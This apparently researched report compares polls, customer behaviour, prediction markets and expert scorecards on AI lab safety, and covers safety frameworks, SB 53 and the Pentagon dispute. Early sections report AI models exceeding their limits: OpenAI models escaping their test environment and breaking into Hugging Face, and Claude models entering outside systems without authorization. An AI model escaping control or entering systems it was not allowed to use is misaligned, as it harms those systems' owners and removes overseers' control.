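# Which AI labs are safest: how public opinion and markets compare with expert scorecards

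## What does it mean to call an AI lab safe, and who judges it?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Both the public and specialists judge which labs are safest. The public does so through polls, purchases and markets where traders bet on events. Specialists grade labs against published criteria and check whether the labs kept their promises.

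In 2026 the public and the experts ranked Google differently. Morning Consult, an American polling company, asked US adults in March and April how far they trusted the leading AI brands. Google's Gemini had the highest net trust, with 38 percent trusting it minus 15 percent distrusting it (Laughlin, *The AI Trust Report*, 2026). In July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI labs. The panel put Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

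The public and the experts may both be right, because they were answering different questions. Morning Consult asked whether people trusted each brand to "do the right thing", without mentioning safety. The experts read evidence about how each company assesses and controls the risks of its models. For Google, the public rated Gemini, a Google-branded consumer product, while the experts rated Google DeepMind, the organization that builds it.

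### Four meanings of "safe"

Most people encounter AI safety through how a model behaves when they use it. A safe model gets its facts right, refuses to help with a crime and does not egg on a user in distress. Anyone with an account can judge this, but only from their own conversations, and the worst failures are so rare that most users will never see one. Public worries also tend to concern daily life. In a May 2026 survey that Laughlin reports, respondents agreed most often with the complaints that AI companies' products spread misinformation and threaten jobs. One in five saw a real risk that the products would end human civilization.

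That last worry belongs to another meaning of safety, the management of severe risks. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on the developers of the largest models, contains one of the few exact definitions of a severe risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Customers have no way of knowing how well a lab guards against these risks. Using a model doesn't show them, for example, whether thieves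 could copy it from the lab's servers.

A lab can also be safe in the sense that it keeps its promises. This measures a company against a standard that it largely set for itself, so a lab that promises almost nothing can have a perfect record. Labs can also change their promises. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signing companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change in public. If a lab drops an inconvenient pledge a month before it would have applied and publishes its reasons, people can reasonably disagree about whether it kept its word.

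Finally, "safe" can mean having no record of incidents, meaning reported events in which an AI system caused real harm or easily could have. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale just described, and the other covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A lab can therefore have an alarming event on its record and still have fully complied with the reporting rules.

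Clean records also call for some caution. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as having disclosed such events by the end of September 2026. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorization. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's lab, were not on the list, but it would be rash to count that in their favor without knowing how hard they had looked. A case like this becomes public only if someone at the lab finds it in the logs and the lab agrees to publish it.

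### Branding, disclosure and practice

Whatever judges mean by "safe," they can base their judgment on a lab's branding, disclosure or practice. Branding is the company's name, its advertising, the reputation of its other products and how its leaders come across in public. Disclosure is what the lab tells the public about its safety work. Practice is what the lab does about safety, whether or not it tells anyone.

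Branding can affect trust without the other two. Google Search is the most trusted brand in Japan, and Laughlin says this gives Gemini a "structural advantage" there. A good search engine is little reason to expect careful testing for bioweapons risks, though it may well be a reason to expect a good chatbot.

A lab's actual practices matter most, and outsiders mostly learn about them from what the lab discloses. Much of the work involves models that nobody outside the company can use yet, and the staff who do it are bound by confidentiality. Even governments can depend on what a lab chooses to announce. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

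Disclosure laws only partly close the gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. This verification happens largely out of public view. Under SB 53, developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, which they may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Reports of critical incidents and summaries of the risks from models that labs use internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the public will get a yearly report on incidents, but it will leave out the companies' names, so readers can't use it to compare labs.

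The experts work under the same limits. The panel behind the AI Safety Index used public materials and a survey that the companies filled in themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and it acknowledged that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Graders can praise or criticize what a lab discloses, but when a lab discloses nothing, they have to guess whether it did the work.

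Leaks sometimes reveal lab practices that no lab would put in a safety report. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Regulators can also examine what labs do. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself since 2 August 2026, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains. Independent auditors may become a third source of evidence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* covers state laws that the governor's office describes as setting the first American standards for outside audits of AI. All of this is recent, and for most of the time people have been ranking labs, they have had only the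 labs' own accounts and occasional leaks.

### The judges

Six groups of people produce the judgments that later sections compare.

- Poll respondents say whether they trust a company or a brand, usually without having studied what it does about safety.
- Customers choose a model, pay for it or cancel, and price and quality weigh on every one of those choices.
- Traders on prediction markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so that the price works as an estimate of its probability.
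- Expert panels read a file of evidence on each lab and award grades, using their own judgment about what counts for most.
- Document scorers mark a lab's published policies and reports against a fixed list of criteria.
- Promise trackers collect a lab's public pledges and check them one at a time.

A scorecard is the published grades of a panel or of document scorers, and a commitment tracker is a promise tracker's record. The groups differ in how close they are to a lab's practice. Poll respondents are closest to its branding. Customers know the product well but know very little about the company. Panels work mainly from what labs disclose, and document scorers work entirely from it. Promise trackers want to know about practice, but the proof that a lab ran a promised test is very often the lab's own statement. Traders can ignore branding, disclosure and practice because they profit only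 by being right about the event, though someone still has to determine from public information whether it happened.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and pause commitments

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first lab adopted one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

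Most of these policies work in roughly the same way. The lab first describes how a model might contribute to a disaster, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that danger becomes serious. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR read, one threshold was the ability to give significant help with such weapons to people who have only a basic technical background. The lab tests its models against the threshold, typically during training, before release and again afterwards. When a model comes close, the lab has to add safeguards against misuse and tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them while the model is still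 being developed.

The obvious weakness is that the lab usually sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed them. SB 53 changes this a little by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and barring it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

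A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Each major model gets its own system card, while the framework applies to the company and stays in force across models. In California, a system card can also serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. The largest developers' reports must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law lets the lab choose which tests to run.

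A pause commitment is a pledge to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger level without adequate safeguards. Companies have more at stake in this pledge than in any other part of a framework, because honoring it could mean giving up a product while competitors carry on. At Seoul the companies pledged, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Stopping release and stopping development are separate promises, and the second demands more because it means halting work on the model itself. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies made both promises: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a firm based in Abu Dhabi. The Future of Life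 Institute reported that by the following summer the first four of these had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited what their competitors might do.

### Promises and rules since 2023

Promise trackers and document scorers return to the same few texts, some of them voluntary and some of them law.

- July 2023, the White House commitments. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. These included testing models inside and outside the company before release, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

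- May 2024, the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Four more joined later. The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the commitments, which are voluntary. They include public transparency about how each company carries them out, except where that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

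- July 2025, the EU Code of Practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with the most advanced models. A company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, because the Act's obligations apply either way. They took effect in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

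- September 2025, California's SB 53. Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same subjects, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

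- September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to set up internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding"; it creates no legal duty. It also had no dates until December, when the companies accepted the first ones, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. No date binds the auditors to finish their work.

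## Which AI companies does the public trust, and how many people have a view?

Americans trust the AI products of Google and Microsoft more than the specialist labs, though most people have no opinion on several labs. In the spring of 2026, 73 percent of US adults had no view on Anthropic and 80 percent had none on xAI. When pollsters leave out people with no view, the ranking changes a lot, and Anthropic rises well above OpenAI. Pollsters did not ask about safety in any of the polls that rank the companies.

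### Trust in each brand

The fullest figures come from the Morning Consult survey that put Gemini first. Respondents said whether they trusted a brand to "do the right thing" a lot, some, not much or not at all, or that they had no opinion. Each month, between 700 and 5,000 people in each country rate each brand. The table shows percentages for seven brands from the combined US results for March and April 2026, which Laughlin published. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, and DeepSeek is a Chinese lab.

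| Brand | A lot | Some | Not much | Not at all | No opinion | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 17 | 21 | 8 | 7 | 47 | +23 |
| Copilot | 15 | 22 | 9 | 7 | 47 | +21 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 19 | 11 | 12 | 44 | +9 |
| Meta AI | 17 | 21 | 13 | 17 | 32 | +8 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 73 | +8 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 68 | 0 |
| xAI | about 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 80 | about -2 |

(For xAI, "a lot" is the remainder after subtracting the other answers from 100.)

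Meta AI and Anthropic both have net trust of +8 points, but far more people have an opinion on Meta AI. Two-thirds of Americans have a view of it, with 38% trusting it and 30% distrusting it. Only about a quarter have a view of Anthropic, with 17% trusting it and 9% distrusting it. OpenAI's net trust is one point higher than both, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

Over the year to April 2026, Gemini gained 6 points of net trust, and Laughlin found it was the only AI brand to gain trust consistently. Anthropic gained 1.4 points. Copilot lost 0.6 points, DeepSeek 1.5, OpenAI 2.2, Meta AI 5 and xAI 5.5. Many people are undecided, and Laughlin cautions that these are "not hardened opinions".

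The list also mixes products with companies. Google and Microsoft appear under the names of their assistants, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear under their company names, although most people know them through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. ChatGPT, which Morning Consult tracks separately, has a net trust of +18 in the US, twice OpenAI's, even though OpenAI makes ChatGPT and applies the same safety framework to it. If the list had used ChatGPT's name, OpenAI would have come close behind Copilot.

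### How many people have heard of the labs

In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) of the California Institute of Technology report a survey of 2,187 registered voters that they ran with the polling company YouGov from 13 to 20 March 2026. They asked, "Which of the following companies have you heard of?" Ninety-six percent of voters had heard of Google, and the same share had heard of Amazon. At least 92 percent had heard of each of Apple, Microsoft and Meta. Fewer had heard of OpenAI (74 percent), Anthropic (47 percent), DeepSeek (42 percent) and xAI (15 percent). Only 1.8 percent said they had heard of Moros, a company the researchers invented, which indicates that few people ticked boxes at random.

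Many people recognize a company without having a view of it. Nearly half of these voters recognized Anthropic's name, but only about a quarter of Morning Consult's respondents said whether they trusted it. The pattern was reversed for xAI, with 20 percent of adults giving Morning Consult an opinion on it but only 15 percent of voters having heard of it. The two samples differ, but some of the people who rated xAI were probably guessing.

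Many more people recognize the names of AI products. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults which AI tools they had heard of, showing the maker's name beside each one. Ninety percent knew ChatGPT, 83 percent Gemini and 51 percent Claude. Grok, shown with "xAI / Elon Musk", also reached 51 percent. So roughly half the country knows of xAI's chatbot or its owner, though hardly anyone knows the lab's name.

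### The Harris reputation ranking

A different poll put Anthropic far ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations in the US that the news site Axios publishes with the polling company Harris (Axios, 2026).

Harris makes the ranking in two stages. In December 2025 it asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. It kept the 100 companies named most often, counting subsidiaries and brands toward their parent companies. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026 it surveyed another 18,523 people, who could rate a company only if they said they were very or somewhat familiar with it. Each company's score comes from about 325 raters, whom Harris weights to match the adult population.

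Axios and its partner, The Harris Poll, describe the rating stage differently. Axios says each person rated three companies on seven dimensions of reputation, while The Harris Poll says two companies and six dimensions. Two companies per person fits the totals better, since it would produce about 37,000 ratings, close to the 32,500 that 325 raters for each of 100 companies would give.

Harris also changed what it scores in 2026. It kept trust, character and business trajectory, removed growth, innovation, values and good causes, and added relevance, meaning how meaningful and present a company is in society. Axios reports that company scores differed from those under the old model by 0.1 points on average. This suggests the change had little effect on the list as a whole, but an average can hide larger rises and falls for single companies. Anthropic has no earlier rank to compare, because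 2026 was its first year in the poll (The Washington Times, 2026).

With 325 raters per company, differences between neighboring ranks probably mean very little, but a gap of 53 places is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is in general reputation, though, so a fast-growing company constantly in the news could score well on business trajectory and relevance without doing any safety work.

### Why leaving people out changes the order

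Anthropic and OpenAI are tied in one poll and 53 places apart in another, and much of the explanation is who gets to answer. Morning Consult counts everybody. People with no opinion add nothing to either side, so they pull a little-known brand's net trust toward zero, however much the few who know it like it. If the people who don't know a brand give no opinion, the arithmetic is simple:

score among all respondents = score among those who know the brand × share who know it

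From February to July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tools they thought gave accurate or inaccurate information. ChatGPT had a net score of 30.3, Gemini 25.3 and Claude 14.4. But only 59.3 percent of these users had heard of Claude, compared with 94.3 percent for ChatGPT. YouGov also published Claude's score among those who had heard of it, which was 24.3, or 14.4 divided by 0.593. The same calculation raises ChatGPT's score only to about 32. Counting only people who had heard of each tool therefore halves ChatGPT's lead over Claude, from 16 points to 8.

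Leaving out people with no opinion changes the Morning Consult figures in a similar way. Anthropic's net trust rises from 8 to about 30, while OpenAI's rises from 9 to 16 and Meta AI's from 8 to 12. Gemini and Copilot still lead, at 43 and 40, but Anthropic is now a clear third. Filtering makes a lab that people dislike look worse. Only 11 percent of all adults distrust xAI, but Laughlin puts the figure at 37 percent among those aware of it, the fifth highest of the 3,198 brands that Morning Consult tracks in the US.

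A filter also changes who answers. Alvarez and colleagues found that voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than voters with no more than a high school education. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans, and men about 12 points more likely than women. Having more graduates among the raters probably raises Anthropic's score, because college graduates trust AI brands more than other adults do (average net trust of 17.9 against 8.3, according to Laughlin), but Democrats trust AI brands less, so having more of them probably lowers it. Harris's weighting can correct for the number of graduates among the raters, but not for other differences between people who have gone out of their way to learn about an AI lab and people who haven't.

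The effect is most extreme for very small companies. Caliber, a reputation consultancy, interviewed 1,177 Americans in September 2025 for *Few People Trust AI* and gave companies a "Trust & Like Score" out of 100. Cohere, a lab that sells mainly to businesses, scored highest with 81, and Meta scored lowest with 61. Caliber's conclusion that "smaller players are more trusted" seems too strong, because fewer than one in ten respondents had heard of Command, Cohere's model. Cohere's score may well be based on a hundred people or fewer, many of whom may use the product at work.

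The score among all adults better reflects a company's goodwill in the country, while the filtered score better reflects what people think of it when they have some reason to hold a view. But "familiar" in these polls means knowing the company or its product, so someone can be very familiar with ChatGPT without having heard of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### Polls that come close to asking about safety

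No published poll seems to have asked Americans which lab is the safest. Verasight came closest, in the same June survey. The US government and Anthropic were then in a public dispute over a model, and Verasight asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The government got 30 percent and Anthropic 14 percent, while 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans preferred the government by 38 percent to 9 percent, and Democrats also trusted it more, according to Verasight. The question is about safety, but it compares a lab with a government, so a person who answered "the government" could still think Anthropic is safer than all its competitors.

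Another poll compared the people who run the companies. In August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab gave just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 the names of nine technology executives and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (quoted in Wilkins, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella came first, with 35 percent. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) lists OpenAI's Sam Altman next at 31 percent, then Elon Musk at 30 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg at 29. Google's Sundar Pichai had 26 percent and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 24.

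Altman ranks above Amodei here, although Anthropic is far above OpenAI in the Harris ranking. This may be partly because the respondents were younger and were judging a person, but the answer options may matter as much. The reported shares for trust and distrust add up to 100, which leaves no room for "don't know". Someone who had never heard of Amodei may have picked "don't trust". Harris would not have let that person rate Anthropic, and Morning Consult would have recorded no opinion. Fame can't explain the whole order, since Nadella ranks above Musk, who is better known.

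*Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the consultancy Slingshot Strategies, put recorded, open-ended questions to 1,087 US adults between 23 March and 3 April and transcribed their spoken replies. One question named xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir (which makes data-analysis software), Anthropic and Google, along with most of their AI products, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy, surveillance and profit. These concerns overlap with safety, but they are very different from concerns such as whether a company tests its models for help with bioweapons.

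Anyone who wants a public ranking of labs by safety therefore has to use general trust as a loose substitute.

### AI companies as a group

Trust in the industry as a whole is low in every poll. For the largest, the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Fifteen percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Twenty percent trusted the federal government, and 43 percent trusted independent experts.

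Anthropic commissioned this survey, which is a reason to treat its results with some care. It is unlikely that Anthropic tilted the question in AI companies' favor, since the result is unfavorable to them. But Anthropic links the findings to its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety testing, and evidence of public support for regulation is useful to a company that wants it. Verasight, which has no such proposals to promote, found similar support. In its June survey, 89 percent supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Respondents were also suspicious of the companies' own proposals for regulation. 43 percent thought these were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

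Other pollsters found much the same mood.

- In May 2026 Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of -14. Only 13 percent agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products do.
- In July, AI companies were viewed favorably by 23 percent and unfavorably by 65 percent in Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). The poll covered only battleground congressional districts, so it isn't a national figure.
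- In September, nearly three in four Americans thought that technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

Question wording also affects whether people rate the government above AI companies. Morning Consult's respondents gave the federal government a score of -28 for using AI responsibly, twice as negative as the AI companies' score. The government ranked above the companies in the Anthropic survey and in Verasight's question about judging a model. People may think that officials would use AI badly but still want them to oversee it.

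In Morning Consult's results, AI companies score -14 as a group, but the AI brands in its March and April table average about +8 when people rate them one at a time. The most likely reason for the gap is that a brand name reminds people of an app they use and find helpful, while "AI companies" reminds them of layoffs and fake videos. If so, the brand scores partly measure how much people like the products.

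### What people are judging

Other results support that reading. Laughlin found that the share with no opinion on any given brand was about 20 points higher among adults who don't use AI, so much of the trust in these brands comes from people who have tried the products. When YouGov asked recent users which AI tool they "like/prefer using the most", 33.7 percent chose ChatGPT, 18.2 percent Gemini and 6.1 percent Claude, and the three ranked in the same order for accuracy. People's jobs affect which tools they encounter. Claude was the favorite of 7.1 percent of knowledge workers, such as programmers and lawyers, but only 1.9 percent of frontline workers, such as drivers and cooks.

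Opinions of an AI product also depend on the company behind it. Meta AI is the only brand on which most non-users have an opinion. Laughlin attributes this to the prominence of Facebook and Meta, so these people are presumably judging a social network. Slingshot Strategies found that views of Grok had more to do with how people already felt about Elon Musk than with the chatbot. Google probably benefits from its search engine in the same way. YouGov also notes that preference for Gemini rose 6.8 points between February and July, while Google was making the brand more visible across its products.

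News coverage can make public opinion reflect a lab's conduct more closely. Several of Slingshot's respondents praised Anthropic for its stance on military and surveillance uses of AI, and Harris's interviews overlapped with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over those uses. The dispute may have raised Anthropic's reputation, though the effect can't be measured without an earlier score. But some people miss the news. When Slingshot described how Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, many without their consent, 13 percent of respondents said they hadn't heard about it.

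Politics has a growing influence on trust. Axios reported that OpenAI's Harris score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, but that figure is uncertain because splitting its 325 raters by party leaves perhaps 100 on each side. The partisan gap also widened in Morning Consult's average for AI brands, where net trust fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026 but held near 18 among Republicans. The Harris Poll attributes the divide to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power and to the Trump administration's embrace of AI, neither of which has much to do with how carefully a particular lab tests its models.

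The widest differences are between countries. Morning Consult found that ChatGPT's net trust was +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India, +18 in the United States, +11 in the United Kingdom and +3 in Canada. Some of the gap may come from differences in how people in each country answer surveys. OpenAI has the same safety framework in all five countries, so differences in how it manages severe risks can't explain the gap.

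## What do customers, investors and prediction markets say about lab safety?

No real-money market with many traders lets people bet on which AI lab is safest. Traders bet on which lab will have the most capable model, businesses seem to buy on quality and cost, and investors look for profit. In early 2026, many consumers switched from ChatGPT to Claude on principle, but the issue was military contracts. All these people have money or effort at stake, so their judgments may be more considered than those of poll respondents, but they usually aren't judgments about safety.

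### How a prediction market works

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 40 percent chance expects to collect 40 cents on average, for a profit of 10 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent does better by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the price in cents where they balance serves as the traders' joint estimate of the probability in percent. As Fortune explains, traders bet against one another and can close out a contract at any time, so the price can move as soon as news arrives.

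A prediction market contract on lab safety would need a measurable event. The law firm Steptoe's *It's not on the house* describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B "performed" at the Super Bowl, where she appeared briefly in the background without a microphone. The question "Is Google DeepMind safe?" would be much harder to settle. Traders also need a judge they trust, and that judge will usually depend on what the labs disclose.

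Prediction markets with more traders can also be more accurate. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) examined contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two big real-money sites, from January 2024 to March 2026. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading had more accurate prices. There was no significant relationship for shorter contracts.

Finally, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* gives Anthropic 55 percent, OpenAI 48 and Google DeepMind 35, with nine traders. Nobody would survive to collect on a correct answer. Even if the traders are sincere, Anthropic's high price may only mean that they expect it to build the most powerful AI.

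### The contracts that exist

Most trading on real-money prediction markets has nothing to do with AI. Asterisk found that sports made up roughly 90 percent of the volume on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80 percent on Polymarket. About $25 million of the AI trading is on which labs will have the top models on certain dates. These contracts are usually settled using Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. According to DeFi Rate, Google had the top three models on Arena's text leaderboard on 24 November 2026, any of which could win Polymarket's contract for the company. The contracts therefore pay out on capability, or at least on popularity with Arena's voters.

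Traders bet on other news about the labs. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* reported nearly $10 million of bets in one week on an OpenAI model. ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic's CEO be arrested by December 31, 2025?* shows $169,000 of trading on a Polymarket contract on whether Dario Amodei would be arrested. Neither site seems to have a contract on which lab is safest.

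Most forecasting questions about safety appear on sites that don't use real money. Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates into a forecast, while Manifold users trade with play money called mana.

- **A safety pause.** Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether any of the three would announce a pause in large training runs before 2026, citing safety. The forecast was 2.5 percent, with 85 forecasters, and later fell to 0.3 percent. A copy on Manifold stood at 4 percent. None of the three appears to have announced such a pause.
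- **Safety teams.** Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 64 percent chance that some leading lab would have no internal safety team in 2026. The question resolved yes.
- **Outside testing.** Forecasters put the chance that some lab will release a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of its dangerous capabilities at 75 percent, up from 51 percent in an earlier forecast.
- **Cooperation.** Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate* gives an 11 percent chance that every frontier lab will be working with another on safety research at the start of 2030.

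These questions all group several labs together, so the answers can't be used to rank the labs. An announced pause of any length, even one day, would also have satisfied the pause question.

A few Manifold markets focus on one lab's standards. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* used AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a danger level from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. The market had 60 traders and resolved yes in May 2025. In Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, nine traders put the chance of such an announcement by the end of 2025 at 6 percent.

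These markets are a poor guide to safety because the second kind of bet pays out only if a lab tests its models and publishes a worrying result. A high price could mean that the lab's models are dangerous or that the lab is honest about them. A low price could mean that the lab never looked for problems, and so could a clean incident record.

There seem to be no prediction markets on the grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, or on whether a named lab will break a particular pledge or cause a serious incident. The people who know most about a lab's practices may also be unable to trade, because Drew reports that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Those restrictions are understandable, but they exclude the traders who could make a safety market's forecasts much better informed than public opinion.

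### A market on a safety score

Manifold's market *Which LLM Maker will hold the top Safety Score for Spiral-Bench* comes closest to ranking the labs. It pays out on the developer whose model tops a public leaderboard on 1 January 2027. Anthropic is at 34 percent and OpenAI at 31. Google, xAI, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and "Other" are at 5 percent each.

Only one person has traded in the Manifold market, for a total of 60 mana, and Manifold offers new users 1,000 mana. The last seven answers have identical prices, which probably don't reflect seven separate judgments. If all nine answers started at equal odds of 11 percent, one person buying Anthropic and OpenAI would have produced much the same pattern.

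Even with thousands of traders, the price would still only forecast a test result. Spiral-Bench runs 30 simulated conversations between the model and another model that plays a suggestible user. Three AI judges, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, check for protective behavior, such as pushing back or calming the user down, and for risky behavior, such as encouraging delusions or giving harmful advice. A weighted average gives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

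This is a reasonable way to study how a chatbot treats a vulnerable person. But a developer needs only one high-scoring model to win, even if most of its customers use another. The test doesn't cover whether the company protects its model weights, checks whether its models help with bioweapons, or keeps its promises. The benchmark's makers may also change the scoring before the market closes, so traders are partly betting on its design.

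### The Pentagon dispute

Consumers had an unusually clear chance to choose between two labs in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, The Washington Times reported. On Friday 27 February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026), a label no American company had received before, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems (Kahn, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the value of the contract at up to $200 million.

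The app-data company Sensor Tower estimated how US users reacted. The table shows changes from the day before, as reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | -13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | -13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | -5% | +8% |

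On the Saturday, ChatGPT's uninstalls rose 295 percent from the previous day, and its one-star reviews rose 775 percent. Claude became the top app in Apple's US store that day and passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time on 2 March. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent on the Friday and another 25 percent on the Saturday.

Those percentages make the switch look bigger than it was. ChatGPT's US daily users fell only 2 percent from the previous week, though visits to its website fell 17 percent. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls or canceled ChatGPT subscriptions, and a person can delete the app without canceling.

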